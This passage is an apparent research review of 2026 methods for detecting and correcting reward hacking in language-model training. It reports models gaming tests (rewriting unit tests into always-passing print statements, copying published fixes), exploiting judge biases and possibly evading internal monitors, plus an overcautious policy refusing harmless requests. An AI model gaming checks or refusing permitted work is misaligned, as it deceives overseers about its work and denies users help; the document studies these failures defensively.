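|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6) | 1.25 | 53.2, 85.5 | 73.1, 77.5 | 56.9, 62.0 |
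| InternLM2 (1.8) | 1.10 | 58.9, 78.9 | 74.2, 75.4 | 59.6, 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3) | 1.25 | 46.5, 82.9 | 84.8, 84.4 | 53.0, 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3) | 1.25 | 75.1, 92.4 | 85.5, 86.5 | 69.4, 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7) | 2.50 | 67.9, 90.3 | 72.3, 76.5 | 44.4, 65.1 |
| FsfairX (8) | 1.75 | 57.5, 87.0 | 75.7, 76.6 | 50.5, 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8) | 1.10 | 65.9, 84.4 | 91.2, 89.6 | 54.7, 61.2 |
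| InternLM2 (20) | 1.60 | 73.2, 88.4 | 82.8, 80.9 | 62.7, 63.8 |
| Mean | | 62.3, 86.2 | 79.9, 80.9 | 56.4, 61.7 |

Accuracy on targeted flaws improved in every model, by an average of 24 points rather than the 21.1 stated in the paper's text. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same training pairs, mixed with ordinary preference data, reached an average accuracy of at most 69.6%, but this baseline was weak because it used a frozen reward head and fewer than a thousand training pairs. Accuracy on other flaws fell for three of the eight models, although the text reports that it rose for all of them.

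The gain on RM-Bench is harder to interpret. RM-Mistral alone accounts for about half of it, and Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. They also report results only for hard pairs. SteerRM and the length corrections improved accuracy on such pairs but reduced it on easy ones, so it is unclear from hard pairs alone whether HARVE reduced a bias or reversed it. Results also vary by domain. With GRM-Llama-3.2, for instance, accuracy rose from 26% to 47% on code but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

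Liu and colleagues also estimated a general style direction from long and short good answers, and tested its role in HARVE's gains. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing the hacking directions without their style component raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. The hacking directions therefore contain more than polish or length. Part of the remainder may represent the flaws themselves, since the flawed answers differ from the good ones in content as well as presentation.

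### Training a policy on edited scores

HARVE's evaluation ends with the reward model. In September 2026, *BiasReducer*, which shares its first author, added the missing test. Its edit also removes directions from the reward head, but each direction belongs to a named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. The direction C is the covariance between the final activations and a learned measure of the attribute, and the edit is

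w_new = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The strength λ is set to the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores and combines up to four edits, without using any preference labels. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on hard RM-Bench pairs and by 18.0 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. With a single edit, using the sparse autoencoder's directions directly instead of the covariances gained at most 0.6 points on any of the three tests. Evidently, a feature that detects an attribute well is not always a good direction for removing that attribute's influence on the score.

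The policy experiment used GRPO, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy and training reward | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original score | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited score | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
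| Llama-3.2-3B, original score | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited score | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the edited score prevented most of the growth in length for Qwen and reversed it for Llama, and both policies became less sycophantic than before training. Quality improved for Qwen and was unchanged for Llama. This is better evidence than any benchmark of fixed pairs, because training could lead the policies to answers that exploit the edited score. But both runs used the same reward model, a version of Mistral-7B, which had gained far more from the edit than the other reward models on one of the three benchmarks. The judge also rated attributes that the method already targets, so the table would not show a bias that had moved to an unmeasured attribute.

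## 2026: finding unlisted spurious attributes and correcting the score during training

A correction that developers choose before training covers only the attributes they thought of, and a policy may learn to exploit others. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without either word.

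This comparison does not isolate the effect of the word, because answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. But the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then.

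A list of likely biases would not have included goblins. Fein and colleagues also found unexpected biases in leading reward models, including a preference for the styles of particular language models. Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome's ties to cover unlisted attributes, but the ties come from a fixed dataset, and a policy may learn to write answers unlike any in it. In 2026, several groups therefore looked for spurious attributes in the behaviour of policies and reward models themselves.

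### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from a policy that may already have learned to exploit its reward. They need only answers from this policy and from the model it started as. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[trained(y) / start(y)] + β log Z

An answer that training made much more likely must therefore have had a high reward. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. Beigi and colleagues avoid it with a guessing task. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained policy with four from the starting model, and train a network R to find the trained policy's answer:

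P(answer i is the trained policy's) = exp(R(i)) / Σ exp(R(j)), summed over the five answers

By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to trained(i) / start(i), which equals exp(r(i)/β) / Z. Z is the same for all five answers and cancels, so the best R is r/β plus a constant for each prompt. If training tripled the probability of one answer and left another's unchanged, R should be log 3, or about 1.1, higher for the first answer.

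The next steps split the recovered reward into two parts.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's final activations. Because the output layer is linear, the reward is approximately Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c, where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is the amount that each unit of activity adds.
2. Collect 100 to 500 answers that are known to score highly without being good. Average each feature's contribution ωᵢfᵢ over these answers, subtract its mean over ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation.
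3. Flag every feature whose average contribution is positive and whose standardised value is above 2. The flagged features add up to the hacking part, R_hack, and the rest to the clean part, R_clean.

Beigi and colleagues then repair the policy in one of four ways. Three use reinforcement learning to train it further on R_clean alone, on R_clean − η × R_hack, or on R_clean with a ceiling on the average R_hack. In the fourth, which avoids reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and they fine-tune it on the one with the highest R_clean − η × R_hack, provided its R_hack is low.

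They tested the repairs in a setting with a known true reward, one with a length bias, and one in which the policy had become too cautious.

| Training | True reward | Reward score minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
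| Hacking part subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Hacking part under a ceiling | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

Subtracting the hacking part raised the true reward by 0.86 while the original score fell from 5.38 to 4.79, as one would expect if the policy had been exploiting that score. Training on the clean part alone gave about four fifths of this gain. Subtraction has a larger effect because it turns a bonus into a penalty, as HARVE did with α above 1. The repaired policies still refused about 91% of harmful requests.

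The recovered scores matched the original scores well but imperfectly, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. The abstract gives the highest of these. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, which is an old model.

The larger problem is that the second step requires examples of the hack. For the length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. It can therefore break a known problem into parts that nobody had listed, but it would have found the goblins only if someone had first collected answers containing them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated hacks. Some of the flagged features may also represent useful detail, as with the neurons that CIRM selects.

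*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the collected examples with a second policy trained to search for exploits and a network trained to recognise them from the reward model's activations. An answer counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer and its activations differ from that answer's in a direction unlike the usual difference between preferred and rejected answers. The method needs no list of spurious attributes, but it could mistake an answer that is better in an unfamiliar way for an exploit.

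### Discounting answers that look like shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) corrected the reward during training. They used GRPO to train small language models to solve LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs failed the new tests too. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, mostly without success. After about 25 steps they started rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. They seem to have returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, and limiting how many correct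 programs counted towards training made both models return to cheating sooner.

To detect shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one, an employee closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, while the employee in the matching sentence fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the models' activations for 60 such pairs gives a direction d. For each answer in a GRPO group, they project its activations h onto d and standardise the result:

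z = (h · d − group mean) / group standard deviation

(Wu and Tang describe h as the activations at the prompt's last token. Those would be identical for every answer to the prompt, so h presumably comes from the answer.) They tried two corrections, both applied before GRPO compares the rewards within the group:

subtracted: reward − α × max(z, 0)

multiplied: reward × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z > 0, otherwise unchanged

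Both ignore values of z below zero. With a two-sided penalty of α × z, an answer could gain reward by scoring far below the group's average on the shortcut direction. For α = 2, the value they chose, a failed program with z = −2 would gain 4 points, more than the 3 points for passing the tests. The policy could then learn to suppress the signal instead of solving problems. The one-sided penalty removes this bonus, but it still rewards the policy for moving an above-average answer down to the average, and the average moves as the policy changes.

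The table gives the share of answers in which the model cheated when it could rewrite the tests, followed by its accuracy on LeetCode when it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.9%, 1.2% | 78.9%, 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3%, 6.1% | 53.4%, 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6%, 8.1% | 23.6%, 4.3% |
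| Subtracted correction | 64.8%, 4.2% | 47.8%, 3.0% |
| Multiplied correction | 24.9%, 12.0% | 15.1%, 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5%, 15.2% | 1.9%, 6.8% |

An example shows why the multiplied version works better. A successful cheat receives 3.5 points, and an honest program that compiles but fails receives 0.5. With z = 1 and α = 2, subtraction leaves the cheat with 1.5 points, still more than the honest failure. Multiplication leaves it with −1.6, because σ(z) is above one half for every positive z, which makes the factor negative. With α = 1, the cheat would keep 0.9 points, and Phi-4-mini still cheated in 84.0% of cases in the experiment with that setting. The correction became effective only when it turned the reward negative, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount.

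A correct program with slightly above-average z also loses its entire reward. This did little harm when the models could not cheat. Phi-4-mini's accuracy was 15.0% with the multiplied correction and 15.2% without it. The method also reduced cheating by Qwen3-8B, from 75.2% to 16.0%.

Because the direction comes from general sentences, it might detect shortcuts that nobody has listed, but Wu and Tang tested it on only one. They accept that removing access to the tests is the simpler solution to that shortcut. A judge with a general instruction to look for cheating did nearly as well as the direction, without access to activations.

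A policy trained against an internal detector may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), shaping the reward with internal monitors kept hacking low in all three training runs, while direct penalties were less reliable. After training, the monitors still flagged nearly all hacking answers in a fixed set and raised few false alarms. Because the set did not change with the policy, this result does not rule out new kinds of hacking that the monitors miss.

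### Where developers still need learned scores

Wu and Tang's reward came from running tests, not from a reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe such checkable rewards as the standard for mathematics and programming, because policies can train on them for much longer before the reward stops being useful. Policies can hack these rewards too. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents assigned to repair software sometimes passed the tests by finding the published fix and copying it.

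No program can check answers in counselling or creative writing, so the main alternative to a learned preference score is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge applies to each answer. A rubric rewards only what its authors wrote down, and the judge has its own biases. Baldo and colleagues point out that even psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate answers with a shared rubric.

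Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases in the judge's score to study how a policy finds them. They added 0.5 points whenever an answer had a chosen feature: specific words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one bias in each run.

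Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares good and poor answers from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
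| Instructions | Blessings | – | None |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Format | – | None |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so it becomes common enough for the bonus to take effect. If this holds beyond six runs, the features a policy exploits soonest will also be the hardest to correct for, because their correlation with quality makes them hard to separate from it.

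They think no hacking appeared in the other two runs because the model rarely produced blessings when following instructions, or the required format when answering health questions. The judges in those two runs were just as biased as the others, so a training run without hacking does not show that a judge is unbiased. Longer training might have uncovered both biases.

Hacking always left the policy worse than training on the unbiased judge did, but not always worse than before training. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with the bonus for specific words and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

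Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that reads training logs to detect when hacking starts. The agent had access to the answers and overall scores but not the planted bias. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Each run had only one bias, whereas real judges have several at once.

### Testing explanations by adding and removing a behaviour

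A language model that notices a pattern in high-scoring answers may be wrong about what raised the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests such explanations by rewriting answers.

1. GPT-4o looks at pairs of answers and names behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. A smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate it.
2. The explainer suggests several behaviours for each new pair. Another model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
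3. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. The explainer trains with DPO to prefer explanations that passed over ones that did not.

This test compares rewrites with originals, which Reber and colleagues showed to be unreliable, but it gains some protection by requiring the score to rise when the behaviour is added and fall when it is removed. Suppose the behaviour adds e points to the score and the rewriter's style adds g points to any text. Adding the behaviour then changes the score by g + e, and removing it changes the score by g − e. The score rises in the first case and falls in the second only if e is larger than the size of g, so the test rejects behaviours whose effects are small compared with that of the rewriter's style. Like double rewriting, the test can still go wrong if the rewriter makes different extra changes when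 adding the behaviour than when removing it.

After training, between 38% and 48% of the explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the models, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Most of the plausible-sounding explanations that the language models suggested therefore failed the test, even after the explainer was trained on the test's results.

He and colleagues identified six possible hacks from 50 pairs scored by a version of Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertiveness and stating numerical confidence. In their example of the last, an answer predicts an accuracy of about 70%, and the rewrite adds that this is 80–90% certain. The added figure has no basis in the question, so it should not raise the score, though a well-founded estimate of uncertainty would improve an answer. The researchers used language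 models, not the rewriting test, to judge that these behaviours do not reflect quality.

To correct a reward model, He and colleagues had GPT-4o insert one of the behaviours into the rejected answers in human preference pairs, leaving the preferred answers unchanged. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. As a control, they trained it on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. RewardHackBench is the benchmark of subtly flawed answers introduced with HARVE, JudgeBiasBench tests for known biases, and JudgeBench measures general accuracy. The figures are percentages before training, after the control and after the correction.

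| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone accounted for 60% to 71% of the gain on RewardHackBench. The inserted behaviours mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data brought a third of FsfairX's gain and a fifth of RM-Mistral's. Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, improved by about one point at most. He and colleagues did not use any of the corrected reward models to train a policy.

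### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues look for new hacks throughout policy training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

training reward = score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. It sees their scores, whether each is above or below its group's mean, and the current penalties.
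2. It describes undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. A proposal needs evidence from at least two groups, and another check discards duplicates. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
3. A smaller model checks every answer the policy writes against the list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the answers in a step trigger it.

Policy training continues while GLM 5.2 works, so the search causes no delay, although checking every answer takes extra computation.

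Baldo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and MindEval rated the policy's conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. The creative writing reward model had learned from readers' preferences between stories, and EQ-Bench rated new stories from 0 to 100. The end score is an average over steps 150 to 200.

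| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In training without penalties, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Stopping when the benchmark score peaked would have achieved about two thirds of Dynalize's advantage in counselling and 60% of it in writing, but a developer needs a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop.

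The penalties show which habits the policies had learned. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties. It grew the same way under Dynalize until a penalty for that opening took effect, so the method reacts only after a habit has become visible. In creative writing, almost every story written without penalties eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning the model writes before answering, which the reward model does not score. Training on whole conversations instead of single replies did not prevent hacking.

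GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also rated the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other language models rated the same conversations and found differences at least as large. However, half of the total gain on MindEval comes from one of its five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, exactly what the penalties target. Clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

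### Why the retrained reward model failed

Dynalize also produces a list of hacks with examples, which can be used to correct the reward model permanently. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs for counselling. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

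When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while its reward score kept climbing. Dynalize found 15 penalties this time. Baldo and colleagues call them mostly different from the original 20, but at least six have close counterparts in the first list, including asking several questions at once and repeating what the patient said. The retraining therefore left some of the old biases in place and allowed new ones to appear. One of the new penalties is for replies so short that they seem dismissive, such as "Night." Most of the original penalties were for long-windedness, so the retraining may have overcorrected.

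RewardExplainer's better results are consistent with this failure. He and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs, and Baldo and colleagues' reward model also looked fine on fixed pairs before a policy was trained on it. He and colleagues also built their training pairs by changing one behaviour in an existing answer, while Baldo and colleagues paired separate replies that could differ in many ways. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies that the original reward model scored highly, which could have passed its remaining biases on to the new one. Training a policy on one of RewardExplainer's corrected models would show whether its more carefully controlled pairs make a difference.

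### Estimates or judgements

Dynalize's penalties are not causal estimates. GLM 5.2 identifies behaviours that are more common in high-scoring replies, but this kind of association also biased the naive estimates in *RATE*. Dynalize does not rewrite replies to check whether removing a behaviour lowers their scores. The weight of 0.5 is not an estimate either. If the reward model adds 0.1 points for a behaviour, the penalty turns this into a deduction of 0.4, and if it adds 0.9, a bonus of 0.4 remains. The weight was the same for both tasks, although the reward scores ended near 1 in counselling and near 12 in writing, so the penalties may have had very different effects.

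GLM 5.2 judges which behaviours make replies worse, and in counselling its judgement can override the psychologists' preferences used to train the reward model. For example, repeating a patient's words before asking a question may be padding, but it is also an ordinary way for a counsellor to show understanding. Other behaviours are a problem only when they become frequent. Baldo and colleagues say that one reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, but the model that applies the penalties is given only one conversation at a time, so it penalises "Okay" just as heavily when it is rare as when it is frequent.

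Developers could add the missing estimate by rewriting a sample of replies twice for each proposed penalty, as Reber and colleagues did, and setting the penalty's weight to the measured effect. This would require far fewer model calls than checking all of the roughly 100,000 replies written during training. Someone would still have to judge whether each penalised behaviour is a flaw, but Dynalize produced only 20 penalties for counselling, few enough for the psychologists to review.
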